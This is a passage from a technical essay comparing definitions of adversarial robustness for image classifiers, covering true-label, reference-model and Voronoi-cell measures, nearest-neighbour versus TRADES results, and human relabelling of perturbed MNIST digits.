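These cases favour the true-label rule as a definition, and Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. both adopt it. Calculating the score, however, requires what learning theorists call an oracle, a source that supplies the true label of any input the attacker might produce. For images, the oracle would be a person, who can't label every altered version of every photograph. In a 2026 survey of definitions, Liu includes the true-label rule only for completeness and works with the other two, partly because the true label of a changed input is usually unavailable.

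Ordinary data may not contain enough information to determine the correct label of a perturbed input. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this with two possible true labellings, one that copies the first bit of the input and one that copies the second. The two bits are always equal in the data, so no number of examples is enough to tell which labelling is true. An attacker can flip the first bit of any input, which makes the two labellings disagree, so any classifier is wrong under at least one of them. The classifier's failure rates under the two labellings therefore add up to at least 100%. If both labellings are equally likely to be true, its expected failure rate is at least 50%, even if it is perfect on all unaltered data.

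The true-label rule is also very sensitive to small errors. In the threshold example, a classifier with t = 0.001 mislabels only one input in 2,000, but it scores 79.95%, against 100% for t = 0, because the attacker can reach the tiny error region from a fifth of all inputs. Diochnos and colleagues prove a similar result for uniformly random lists of n bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits can raise the error to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips. This sensitivity is arguably correct for a worst-case measure, since the attacker can produce those mistakes, but it means that a tester with a slightly inaccurate oracle could get a badly wrong score.

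### Ignoring changes that alter the label

Suggala, Prasad, Nagarajan and Ravikumar propose a compromise in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. They introduce a reference classifier g, such as human vision, and count a change from x to x′ against f only if

f(x) = g(x), g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x).

The first condition excludes inputs that f already got wrong, which count as ordinary errors. The second excludes changes that alter the reference label. A constant classifier therefore has no adversarial errors. When Suggala and colleagues train a model, they add the ordinary error to the adversarial error, with an adjustable weight. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also counts only changes that preserve the true label, but it treats an input the classifier already gets wrong as a failure with a change of size zero.

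With the true label as the reference and initial errors included, the perfect threshold scores 100%. The classifier with threshold 0.1 fails only on inputs between 0 and 0.3, so it scores 85%. The constant classifier scores 50%. This ranking is sensible, but the score for threshold 0.1 is 10 points higher than under the true-label rule, because it doesn't count as failures the negative inputs that the attacker moves into the stretch from 0 to 0.1. The proposal removes the penalty for correctly following a changed label, but it doesn't detect excessive invariance.

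Deciding the correct label of a perturbed input requires a reference classifier. Suggala and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that this classifier is Bayes-optimal when the same people provide the labels and judge the robustness. Nobody has the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs. They suggest querying the reference as a black box or replacing it with an approximate one, such as a large network trained on related data. A simpler substitute is to use the label of the nearest stored example.

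Any error in the substitute affects the score. Suppose the reference model in the threshold example has a threshold of 0.1. A classifier that copies the reference then scores 100%, and the perfect classifier scores 85% because it disagrees with the reference between 0 and 0.1. Suggala and colleagues note the same problem in training, where a heavy weight on the adversarial term pulls the model towards the reference, including its mistakes. Pang and colleagues' comparison of probabilities at x′ has a similar weakness, since the true probabilities there are also unknown.

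### The case for keeping the original label

The original-label rule needs no oracle or reference model, because the test set contains every label it uses. Two laboratories with the same test set will therefore agree on what counts as a failure, which is important for a public leaderboard.

A classifier's scores under the original-label and true-label rules can differ by at most m, the share of inputs whose true label changes under some perturbation within ε. For all other inputs, c(x′) = c(x) throughout the ball, so the two rules give the same result. In the threshold example, m is 20%, and the differences are 20, 5 and 10 points. At ε = 0.01, m would be 1%.

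This limit also helps rank models. Two models' scores may each be off by up to m, possibly in opposite directions, so a lead of more than 2m under the original-label rule is also a lead under the true-label rule. If m is 1%, a 3-point lead would hold under the true-label rule, but a 1-point lead might not. Estimating m still requires some knowledge of true labels, for example from people who relabel changed inputs, but the same estimate works for every model.

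In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner prove a related result about the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible clean accuracy, and the most robust classifier. Their bounds use m, the share of inputs within ε of the Bayes boundary, where the Bayes-optimal classifier's label changes. The Bayes-optimal classifier's robust accuracy is at most m below the highest possible, and so is the most robust classifier's clean accuracy. If every input has one certain label, the two classifiers disagree on at most a share m of inputs.

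If m is zero, training for robust accuracy needn't reduce clean accuracy. Suggala and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on 100,000 points from two squares separated by a gap of 2. They used the original labels, which were wrong 30% of the time. The boundary halfway between the squares was 1 unit from each. For ε up to 1, the clean error stayed at 30%, the lowest possible. For larger ε, it could rise, especially when the adversarial term was weighted heavily.

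A slight increase in ε can sharply change a classifier's score under the original-label rule. Suppose half of all inputs are at −0.1 with a negative label and the other half at 0.1 with a positive label. At ε = 0.09, a threshold at 0 scores 100% under this rule. At ε = 0.11, it scores 0%, and a constant classifier scores 50%. Chowdhury and Urner prove that, for some data, exceeding the safe size even slightly makes the most robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree on half of the inputs. Whether ε is small enough therefore depends on the distance between differently labelled inputs.

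### How far the best robust boundary can move

Even if the original-label rule misjudges some classifiers, using it as a training target may do little harm if the classifier it scores highest is close to the Bayes-optimal one. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) described the difference between these two classifiers as an open question and warned that it could be large.

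In one dimension, the distance is determined by a condition on the best robust threshold t. Moving t slightly to the right exposes positive inputs at t + ε and protects negative inputs at t − ε. At the best threshold, the numbers exposed and protected must be equal, so the density of positives at t + ε must equal the density of negatives at t − ε. In the earlier example, these densities are equal for every t between −ε and ε, so all those thresholds tie.

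With uncertain labels, there is usually a single best threshold. Suppose that near zero the density of positives is p + kx and that of negatives is p − 3kx, with k > 0. The Bayes boundary is at 0, where the densities are equal. The balance condition is

p + k(t + ε) = p − 3k(t − ε),

which gives t = ε/2. At ε = 0.2, the classifier with the best robust accuracy has its threshold at 0.1, so its boundary has moved by half of the perturbation size.

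Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a general bound on the distance between the region that the Bayes-optimal classifier labels positive and the region that an optimal robust classifier labels positive. They use the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other, and calculate it within a bounded part of the input space. This distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it may have corners. The result holds for any norm.

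Corners allow a larger shift because rounding one off shortens the boundary. The number of inputs exposed to attack near a boundary is roughly proportional to the boundary's length times ε. In two dimensions, rounding off a corner at scale r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces robust error by about εr. It also mislabels an area of about r², where the densities of the two labels differ by about r, and this adds about r³ to the error. The two effects balance when r is about √ε. Morris and colleagues use this calculation to argue that the √ε rate is probably the best possible.

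The theorem has several assumptions:

- There are only two labels, and the classifier may use any region at all, which a real network can't.
- The densities of both labels are continuous, and their sum is positive everywhere.
- Near the Bayes boundary, the densities change at a limited rate, and the gap between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

When the labels are certain, the threshold example breaks the continuity assumption because the density of positives jumps at zero. Photographs probably break the assumptions too, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise and rarely occur as photographs.

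The bound is a big improvement on an earlier one by Morris and Murray, which was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, ε^(1/(d + 2)) is about 0.999, so shrinking ε barely tightened the earlier bound. The square root of ε is about 0.18. But the new bound's constants still depend on the data and on d. For smooth boundaries, the constant is d times another constant that does not grow with d. Since d × ε is about 96 and two images can be at most 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, the bound is informative for CIFAR-10 only if that other constant is below about 0.01.

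Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets. For a smooth boundary, it requires roughly ε^(−2d) examples, where d is the number of input values, leaving out constants and logarithms. With ten input values and ε = 0.1, that is 10²⁰ examples. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the original-label rule is, in principle, a reasonable training target at small ε, but it doesn't show that the rule ranks two trained networks correctly. The 2m limit is more useful for ranking networks because it applies to any pair of classifiers.

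## Using the nearest labelled example as the reference

Robust accuracy can contradict even the labels in the test set, because one labelled example may lie within ε of another with a different label. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2023), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, illustrate this with two points in a plane, (1, 1) in class A and (2, 1) in class B. The straight-line distance between them is 1.

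When ε is below 0.5, the discs of radius ε around the two points don't touch, and a vertical border at 1.5 makes both points robust. When ε is 0.5 or more, both discs contain the midpoint (1.5, 1). Any label a classifier gives the midpoint counts as an error for one of the two points, so robust accuracy can't exceed 50%, although a classifier can still label both points correctly.

At ε = 1, the disc around each point contains the other point. For (1, 1) to be robust, the classifier must output A everywhere within 1 of it, including at (2, 1), which is labelled B. Every classifier that gets both points right therefore has a robust accuracy of 0%, while a constant classifier, which gets one of them wrong, scores 50%.

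A tester can avoid the conflict by keeping ε small, but the closest pair of differently labelled examples then limits ε for the whole data set. Kim and colleagues object that such a test doesn't measure robustness to larger changes, even around examples that are far from any with a different label.

### Stopping at the halfway line

Their solution is to limit how far the attacker can go towards other examples. The Voronoi cell of a data point x is the set of inputs that are closer to x than to any other data point:

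Vor(x) = {x′ : d(x, x′) < d(z, x′) for every other data point z},

where d is the chosen distance. The attacker may move x only within ε and only inside this cell. The resulting score, Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy, is called Voronoi accuracy here for short:

VA(ε) = the share of data points x for which f(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in Vor(x) with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

In the two-point example, the cells meet at the vertical line through 1.5. The table compares three classifiers: one with a vertical border at 1.5, one with a vertical border at 1.3, and one that always predicts A.

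| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Voronoi accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Robust accuracy, ε = 1 | Voronoi accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border at 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Border at 1.3 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the border at 1.3, an attacker needs to move (1, 1) by only 0.3 to get the answer B, so this point fails at both sizes. The point (2, 1) never fails under the Voronoi rule, because the attacker would have to move it past 1.5 to reach the border.

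The repair works because two cells can't overlap. An input in both would have to be closer to each of the two data points than to the other. Writing R(x) for the allowed set of x, Kim and colleagues state the condition as

R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) = ∅ for any two different data points x₁ and x₂.

No data point can then serve as an adversarial version of another, so a classifier never has to get one example wrong to be robust at another. The cells come from earlier work on adversarial training. Kim and colleagues added the limit ε and turned the result into a measure. A 2020 version of their proposal, called "genuine adversarial accuracy", also aimed for a robustness score that doesn't conflict with clean accuracy, and it already identified the nearest-neighbour classifier as the most robust.

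### Which classifier gets the best score

Voronoi accuracy never increases as ε grows. It requires success on every allowed change, and a larger ε can add allowed changes but never remove them, because the Voronoi cell stays the same.

At small sizes, it equals robust accuracy. Let D be the smallest distance between any two data points, and suppose that ε < D/2. If x′ is within ε of x, and z is any other data point, the triangle inequality gives

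D ≤ d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε + d(x′, z).

So d(x′, z) is at least D − ε, which is more than ε, while d(x, x′) is at most ε. Every x′ in the ball is therefore closer to x than to z. The whole ball lies inside the cell, so the extra restriction has no effect.

The main theorem concerns the other extreme, where ε grows without limit and only the cells restrict the attacker. Kim and colleagues prove that the nearest-neighbour classifier (1-NN), which gives each input the label of the closest stored example, then has the highest possible score. They also prove that no other classifier has it, apart from differences on the boundaries between cells. The proof has two halves:

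1. If x′ is in the cell of x, then x is its nearest data point, so 1-NN answers c(x). This holds for every data point and every ε, so 1-NN always scores 100%.
2. Suppose that a classifier f scores 100% in the limit. By monotonicity, it scores 100% at every finite ε. Since the data set is finite, this means that no data point fails. Now take any input x′ that isn't on a boundary. It lies in the cell of some data point x, and at ε = d(x, x′) the attacker can reach it. So f(x′) = c(x), which is also the answer of 1-NN.

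The theorem requires each data point to have a single label. The boundaries between cells are infinitely thin under ℓ2, so they hardly matter, but they can be thick under ℓ∞, the usual norm for CIFAR-10. For example, the point (1.2, 4) is at ℓ∞ distance 3 from both (1, 1) and (2, 1), because the vertical difference is the largest in both cases. All points near it are also equidistant from the two. None of these inputs belongs to either cell, so a classifier can give them any label without affecting its score.

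Voronoi accuracy at large ε doesn't have order agreement with robust accuracy. If we change 1-NN's answer to B in a tiny disc around (0.2, 1) in the two-point example, the minimal adversarial distance of (1, 1) is still 0.5, because the border at 1.5 is closer than the disc. The robustness curve therefore doesn't change. But at ε = 1, Voronoi accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, because the attacker can reach the disc without leaving the cell. This seems more a strength than a weakness, because robust accuracy can't detect the disc when a change towards the other example has already made the point fail.

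### Computing the allowed set

For ℓ2, the condition d(x, x′) < d(z, x′) means that x′ lies on x's side of the flat surface midway between x and z. The inputs on that side form a half-space, so x's Voronoi cell is the overlap of half-spaces, one for each other data point. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each cell has 49,999 conditions.

Most of the other labelled examples can be ignored when ε is moderate. If ε is less than half of d(x, z), the whole ball lies on x's side of the surface between x and z, so z imposes no limit. Suppose x's nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1.4 and 3, and all others are further away. Half of 3 is more than 1, so at ε = 1 only the first two matter, and two half-spaces describe exactly which points in the ball are allowed.

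At ε = 2, the third neighbour also matters. A tester who wants to keep only two half-spaces can still bound the score from both sides:

- Keeping the radius at 2 makes the allowed set too large, so the score is a lower bound on Voronoi accuracy. It is still at least as high as robust accuracy, which has no half-spaces at all.
- Reducing the radius to just below 1.5, where the third neighbour begins to matter, makes the allowed set too small, so the score is an upper bound.

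Both bounds assume that the tester can find every error in the chosen set, but an attack usually can't. If it searches the smaller set, its result is still an upper bound on Voronoi accuracy. If it searches the larger set, the result could be too high or too low, because the extra points can lower the measured accuracy while missed errors raise it.

### Changing the data changes the score

Because the cells depend on the data set, adding an example can change a classifier's score even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose the classifier's border is at 1.3 and we add a second A at (1.2, 1) to the two-point example. The cell of (1, 1) now ends at 1.1, so this point no longer fails. The new point fails, and (2, 1) still survives. At ε = 0.4, Voronoi accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, even though the new point shows that the border is too close to class A. Robust accuracy falls from 50% to 33%.

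This happens because the cells also separate examples with the same label, even though changing one A towards another creates no conflict. For example, two near-duplicates split the cell that either would have alone.

With enough data, the measure can approach clean accuracy. In the earlier threshold example, the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the true label changes at 0. As the number of labelled examples grows, each cell shrinks towards a single point, whatever ε is. The score of the classifier with threshold 0.1 then approaches its clean accuracy of 95%, although an attacker with ε = 0.2 can make it wrong on 25% of the inputs. Photographs are much less densely sampled, so the effect on them is smaller, but comparing Voronoi accuracies from data sets of different sizes would still be unwise.

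A perfect classifier can score below 100% when there is too little data. Suppose the only examples are at −0.3 (negative) and 0.1 (positive), and ε = 0.15. An attacker can move the positive example to −0.05, where the true label is negative. The nearest example is still the positive one, so the measure counts the correct answer as an error, and the perfect classifier scores 50%. 1-NN, whose border is at −0.1, scores 100%, even though it is wrong about every input between −0.1 and 0. Robust accuracy gives the same two scores, since 0.15 is less than half the distance between the examples. The Voronoi rule therefore prevents contradictions with stored labels but doesn't provide label validity or attainability.

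A perfect classifier loses points more often when the true border crosses more cells. On a line, a single border crosses at most one cell, so with 1,000 examples the loss is at most 0.1 points. For data spread evenly in d dimensions, the share of cells that the border crosses shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, the border crosses about half of the cells.

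Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out generalisation (performance on inputs outside the data set) and that their measure captures agreement with 1-NN. They add that robust accuracy at small ε also measures this agreement, because the two measures are then equal, and suggest that this might help explain why robustly trained networks often generalise worse. That explanation seems speculative, because at small ε a classifier has to agree with 1-NN only inside small balls around the examples, and classifiers that agree there can differ almost everywhere else.

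### Regions bounded only by other labels

A natural improvement is to let examples limit each other only if their labels differ. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* gives each example x a ball of radius c·ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest example with a different label and c is a constant chosen by the tester. The example counts as an error unless the classifier assigns x's label to every point in the ball.

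If c is at most ½, the balls around two examples x and z with different labels can't overlap. If they did, d(x, z) would be less than c·ρ(x) + c·ρ(z). But ρ(x) and ρ(z) are each at most d(x, z), so the sum is at most 2c·d(x, z), which is at most d(x, z), a contradiction.

Chowdhury and Urner show the benefit with four points. Two differently labelled points on the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1), are only 0.2 apart, so an ε shared by all points can't safely exceed 0.1. The two on the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), are 1.1 apart. A horizontal border at height 1 is optimal for ε up to 0.1, though it passes unnecessarily close to (1, 0.9). With c = ½, that point gets a radius of 0.55. The border is closer than that, so the point fails and the classifier scores 75%. A border that rises on the right to stay halfway between the points scores 100%.

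Balls are also convenient because existing attacks can search them with a different ε for each image. Chowdhury and Urner instead suggest testing randomly drawn points from each ball, which can miss errors and therefore gives an upper bound on the score. They also use such points as extra training data and prove that 1-NN trained on them still approaches perfect accuracy if every input has only one possible label. However, the number of examples in their guarantee includes the factor 3^d × d^(d/2), where d is the number of input values. This factor is already about 6 billion for d = 10.

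*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, defines the regions on the data distribution instead of a finite sample. For an input x whose more likely label is positive, the region is

V(x) = {x′ : x′ is closer to x than to any possible input that isn't more likely positive},

and similarly for negative inputs. An input with evenly balanced labels gets no room at all. The matching ideal classifier gives the Bayes-optimal label to inputs that can occur in the data and, to all other inputs, the label of the nearest input that can. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that this classifier keeps the highest possible accuracy under every change within V(x). They also prove that no classifier can do this for a set of regions that are all strictly larger.

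This definition solves the problem with dense data. In the threshold example, a positive input x can move only halfway to zero, because beyond x/2 it would be closer to the negative inputs. With threshold 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the 10% of inputs between 0 and 0.2 fail.

| Classifier | True-label rule | Voronoi cells, unlimited data | Regions bounded by other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 (perfect) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
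| Threshold 0.1 | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| Always "positive" | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Both kinds of region give the perfect classifier the full score but overstate the robustness of the other two. The attacker is never allowed to move an input across the true border, so neither score can measure excessive invariance. The regions of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri are also hard to use in practice because, as they note, nobody can compute them without knowing which inputs can occur. For photographs, a tester would have to use stored examples instead, which brings back the dependence on the data set.

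### Uncertain and mistaken labels

The theorem of Kim and colleagues requires each data point to have one label, but that label can be wrong. Suppose that 20% of the stored labels are wrong at random, and that ten stored examples lie within ε of a new input. The chance that all ten are labelled correctly is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If any is mislabelled, the attacker can move the input onto it, and 1-NN will give the wrong answer. Adding data makes the attack more likely to succeed, because more mislabelled examples then lie within ε of the input. The Voronoi accuracy of 1-NN on the stored examples still stays at 100%.

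The usual remedy is k-NN, which takes a majority vote among the k nearest examples. For ordinary accuracy, it's enough that k grows with the number of examples n, however slowly, while k/n shrinks to zero. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that robustness within slightly shrunken versions of their regions requires more, because the vote must be correct at every point of a region at once. It is enough for k to grow faster than log n. If it doesn't, the method fails on a simple case where inputs x lie between 0 and 1 and each has a positive label with probability x. 1-NN fails there too, because its k is always 1.

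Wang and colleagues studied balls of fixed size and used a much larger k, of the order of √(d·n·log n). For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 input values and n = 50,000 training images, k is about 41,000, ignoring constants, so most of the training set would vote on every image. They consider such a large k impractical and propose running 1-NN on a modified training set instead.

A small experiment by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri illustrates how a classifier can be accurate without being robust. They used artificial data arranged in overlaid circles, with 20% of the labels flipped, so the best possible accuracy was 80%. They tested two classifiers that weight nearby examples more heavily than distant ones. When the weights fell exponentially with distance, accuracy throughout the regions approached 80% as the training set grew. When the weights fell more slowly, as a power of distance, ordinary accuracy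 was still good, but robustness was poor and got worse for larger regions. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only three trials of 20 test points, but the pattern matches their theory.

### Why a better distance doesn't remove the problem

All these measures assume that the nearest example is a good guide to the correct label, but for photographs, pixel distance is a poor guide. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 size 19. Random noise of the same size left the bird recognisable.

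They define what a perfect distance would have to do. A distance agrees with the true labels if, for every input x, every input x₁ with the same true label and every input x₂ with a different one,

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

Their Lemma 4 proves that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, 1-NN needs only one stored example of each class, because the example with the right label is always closer to a new input than the others. Ten stored photographs would therefore be enough to solve CIFAR-10 perfectly. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides a distance that meets the condition, which is 0 between two inputs if it gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

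The lemma doesn't by itself rule out Voronoi accuracy, because the condition is much stricter than 1-NN requires. On the line with a true border at 0, ordinary distance fails the condition, since −0.05 is closer to 0.05 than to −0.9, yet 1-NN with many examples is almost perfect. A mediocre distance can be good enough if the data are dense, but photographs have thousands of pixel values and the examples are sparse, so accuracy depends mostly on the choice of distance.

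1-NN is itself a reference model, and a weak one for photographs. Kim and colleagues nevertheless present their method as having no reference model, and count this as an advantage over proposals such as that of Suggala and colleagues, whose scores depend on which reference the tester chooses. Two laboratories with the same data and the same distance would indeed get the same cells. Replacing pixel distance with distances between a neural network's internal features might make 1-NN a stronger reference, but the score would then depend on that network, including its mistakes.

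### Nearest neighbours against trained networks

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, provide the most direct evidence on how robust 1-NN is in practice. The paper starts from a guarantee. Suppose the nearest stored example with the wrong label is more than δ further from an input than the nearest one with the right label. Changing the input by less than δ/2 in ℓ2 norm changes its distance to any stored example by less than δ/2, so the nearest example still has the right label.

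For a training image, the nearest example with the right label is the image itself, at distance zero. If the two classes are at least D apart, 1-NN is therefore robust to perturbations of up to D/2 on all training images. For new images, Hagai and Weiss prove the same result only in the limit of infinitely many training examples.

They then compared 1-NN with TRADES, the adversarial training method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They used three image collections with ten categories each: CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). Each collection has 45 possible pairs of categories, such as "dog" against "frog", which gave 135 two-label tasks in total. The ℓ∞ limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the other two. The corresponding ℓ2 limits, 1.74 and 8.4 respectively, were the ℓ2 sizes of a change that alters every value by the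 full ℓ∞ limit.

Hagai and Weiss report that they could calculate the robust accuracy of 1-NN exactly. For the networks they used a gradient attack, so those figures are upper bounds. The table gives test-image averages over the 45 pairs, with TRADES settings chosen separately for each pair to maximise ℓ∞ robustness.

| Collection | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
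|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1-NN | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST | 1-NN | 99.6% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 97.4% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES | 97.0% | 79.1% | 2.1% |

TRADES won under the norm it was trained for, and 1-NN won under the other. Hagai and Weiss emphasise the average of the two, which favours 1-NN on all three collections, by 55.8% to 50.6% on CIFAR-10. Their description of the ℓ2 changes as only slightly different from those used in training is debatable, because an ℓ2 limit of 1.74 allows every change within 8/255 and many others, such as switching three colour values from 0 to 1. The limit is also about 3.5 times the 0.5 used on the ℓ2 leaderboard. However, Hagai and Weiss checked by eye that such changes don't alter the category of CIFAR-10 images.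 Training against both norms barely helped, giving 28.6% robust accuracy under ℓ2.

The MNIST figures for 1-NN can't both be right for the same images and the same kind of attacker. Every change within 0.3 in ℓ∞ is also within 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 in ℓ2. By monotonicity, the ℓ2 figure should be no higher than the ℓ∞ figure, but it is 6 points higher. The guarantee doesn't explain the high ℓ2 figure, because it would require classes to be 16.8 apart. Turning about 280 of the 784 pixels from black to white moves an image that far. The CIFAR-10 results don't have this inconsistency, so they deserve more weight.

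On the CIFAR-10 training images, 1-NN had 100% robust accuracy under both norms in all 45 tasks, while TRADES averaged 74.6% under ℓ∞ and 29.3% under ℓ2. On test images, 1-NN's robust accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. Even without an attack, it misclassified a quarter of the test images, where guessing would misclassify half. A Voronoi score calculated on training images would still rank 1-NN above every network.

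Calculating Voronoi accuracy on test images reduces this problem. Each test image's allowed set includes the image itself, so a model's score can't exceed its clean test accuracy. A 1-NN classifier that stores only training images would therefore average at most 75.1% on these pairs. But the cells would still depend on pixel distances between test images, so at large ε a model would lose points for correct answers wherever the nearest test image has the wrong label.

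Hagai and Weiss also tested all 69 CIFAR-10 models then available on RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard, one of which was trained with 50 million generated images. 1-NN was more robust than almost all of them under ℓ2, and under ℓ∞ on the training images. The networks did much better under ℓ∞ on test images. Hagai and Weiss don't recommend 1-NN on pixel values for classifying images, because its accuracy with a realistic amount of data is far below that of the best networks.

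## Choosing a perturbation size that keeps the label

Robust accuracy has label validity only if no change within ε alters the true label of a test image. Distances to stored examples can't establish this, because the true label depends on what object a person would see. To defend a choice of ε, a tester therefore has to alter some images by up to ε and ask people what they see.

Tramèr and colleagues define the quantity that such a check looks for. For an image x with true label y, it is the size of the smallest change that gives the image another label:

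ε*(x) = the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all δ for which people give x + δ a label other than y.

Images that nobody can label, such as pure noise, don't count as label changes. The share m of inputs whose true label can change within ε is then the share with ε*(x) ≤ ε. If people give an altered image a different label, ε*(x) is at most the size of that alteration. Failing to find such an image doesn't give a lower bound on ε*(x), because a better search might succeed. Human studies therefore give lower bounds on m.

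If ε is too large, a perturbation can change the correct label. Robust accuracy still counts the original label as correct, so it can be too high for a model that is excessively invariant and too low for one that correctly changes its answer, as in the threshold example. A perturbation can also leave an image with no recognisable object. No label is then correct, but every answer except the original label still counts as an error.

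### Digits that people relabel

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 and 0.4. For each of 100 random test digits, their program took training digits of another class, rotated them by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels in the 28-pixel-wide image, and slanted or resized them. It then picked the version closest to the test digit and moved every pixel of the test digit towards that version by no more than the limit. The procedure uses no classifier, so the same altered digits can test any model. One member of the team also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

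Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the raters chose the same new digit. The raters were reliable on unaltered digits. They all agreed on 98 of 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| How the digits were altered | Labels changed, ε = 0.3 | Labels changed, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By the program | 21% | 37% |
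| By hand | 26% | 88% |

With samples this small, the program's figures could be off by 8 to 10 points, but the jump from 26% to 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The likely reason is lost contrast. MNIST digits are nearly white (1) on black (0). At ε = 0.3, an editor can fade the ink to 0.7 and lighten the background to 0.3, which leaves a difference of 0.4. The editor can reduce that difference to 0.2 at ε = 0.4 and to zero at ε = 0.5, where every digit can become the same uniform grey.

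Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 digits for that ε, the network gave the original label to 96% but agreed with the human raters on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the hand-made digits, it agreed with them on 12%. The raters did not keep the original label on 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a model that never changes its answer would also score 63% and 12%.

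The proof behind the 87% is correct, but part of what it guarantees is undesirable. If the hand-made sample is typical, people would relabel 88% of test digits after some change within 0.4. At least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of the digits would then be both certified and relabelled after some such change. For each of those, the certificate guarantees that the network gives a *wrong* answer to some altered version, so the network's robust accuracy under the true-label rule would be at most 25%.

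Other models behaved similarly. An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the altered digits whose label had changed at ε = 0.4. A network trained against attacks of size 0.3 agreed on 16% of them, and Binary-ABS, a defence with 60% measured robust accuracy at ε = 0.4, agreed on 8%.

Training against larger changes made the problem worse. When Tramèr and colleagues raised the training ε from 0.1 to 0.4, measured robust accuracy at 0.4 rose from 0% to 90%, but agreement with people on the relabelled digits fell. Even networks trained with ε below 0.1 did worse on these digits than the undefended network. Training also made networks excessively invariant to changes larger than the training ε, without making them robust at those sizes. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, but it was more invariant than the undefended network to label-changing alterations of 0.3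 and above.

### Why ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

A network can ignore changes that matter to people and still classify nearly every test digit correctly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this is because it can rely on features that predict the label in the collected data but not in general. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and changes of 0.4 barely affect that number. Someone could easily draw a thin 8 or a thick 3, but the test set contains few of them.

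A simplified version of their theoretical example has two input values. The first, x₁, is ½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second, x₂, is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in 99% of the collected data. An attacker who may change each value by up to 0.99 can flip the sign of x₁, and with it the true label, on every input, but can't flip the sign of x₂. A classifier that looks only at x₂ therefore has 99% robust accuracy, but it scores 0% under the true-label rule. A classifier that looks only at x₁ always predicts the true label, yet its robust accuracy at this ε is 0%.

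*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same team, gives a more practical example, a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding removes most small changes, so the classifier is highly robust under ℓ∞. But rounding can also turn two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 into identical inputs, which the classifier must then label the same.

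Jacobsen and colleagues also show that a test for changed answers can miss half of a model's faults. In their artificial task, each input has 500 values and lies on one of two spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3. The classifier measures an input's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the values, and it is still almost perfect on test data. An attacker can change only the ignored values and move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, which changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. If the ignored values start at zero, the required change is √(1.3² − 1²) = 0.83. An attacker can also start with a point on the outer sphere, then shrink the values the classifier uses and enlarge the ignored ones so that the point stays on that sphere but the classifier places it on the inner one. A standard attack finds only this second fault, because it looks for changed answers.

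In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, rotating and shifting the training digits reduced excessive invariance because it made the accidental features less useful. But networks trained on these digits to resist large changes still matched people's labels less often than the undefended network did.

### Attacked photographs at 8/255

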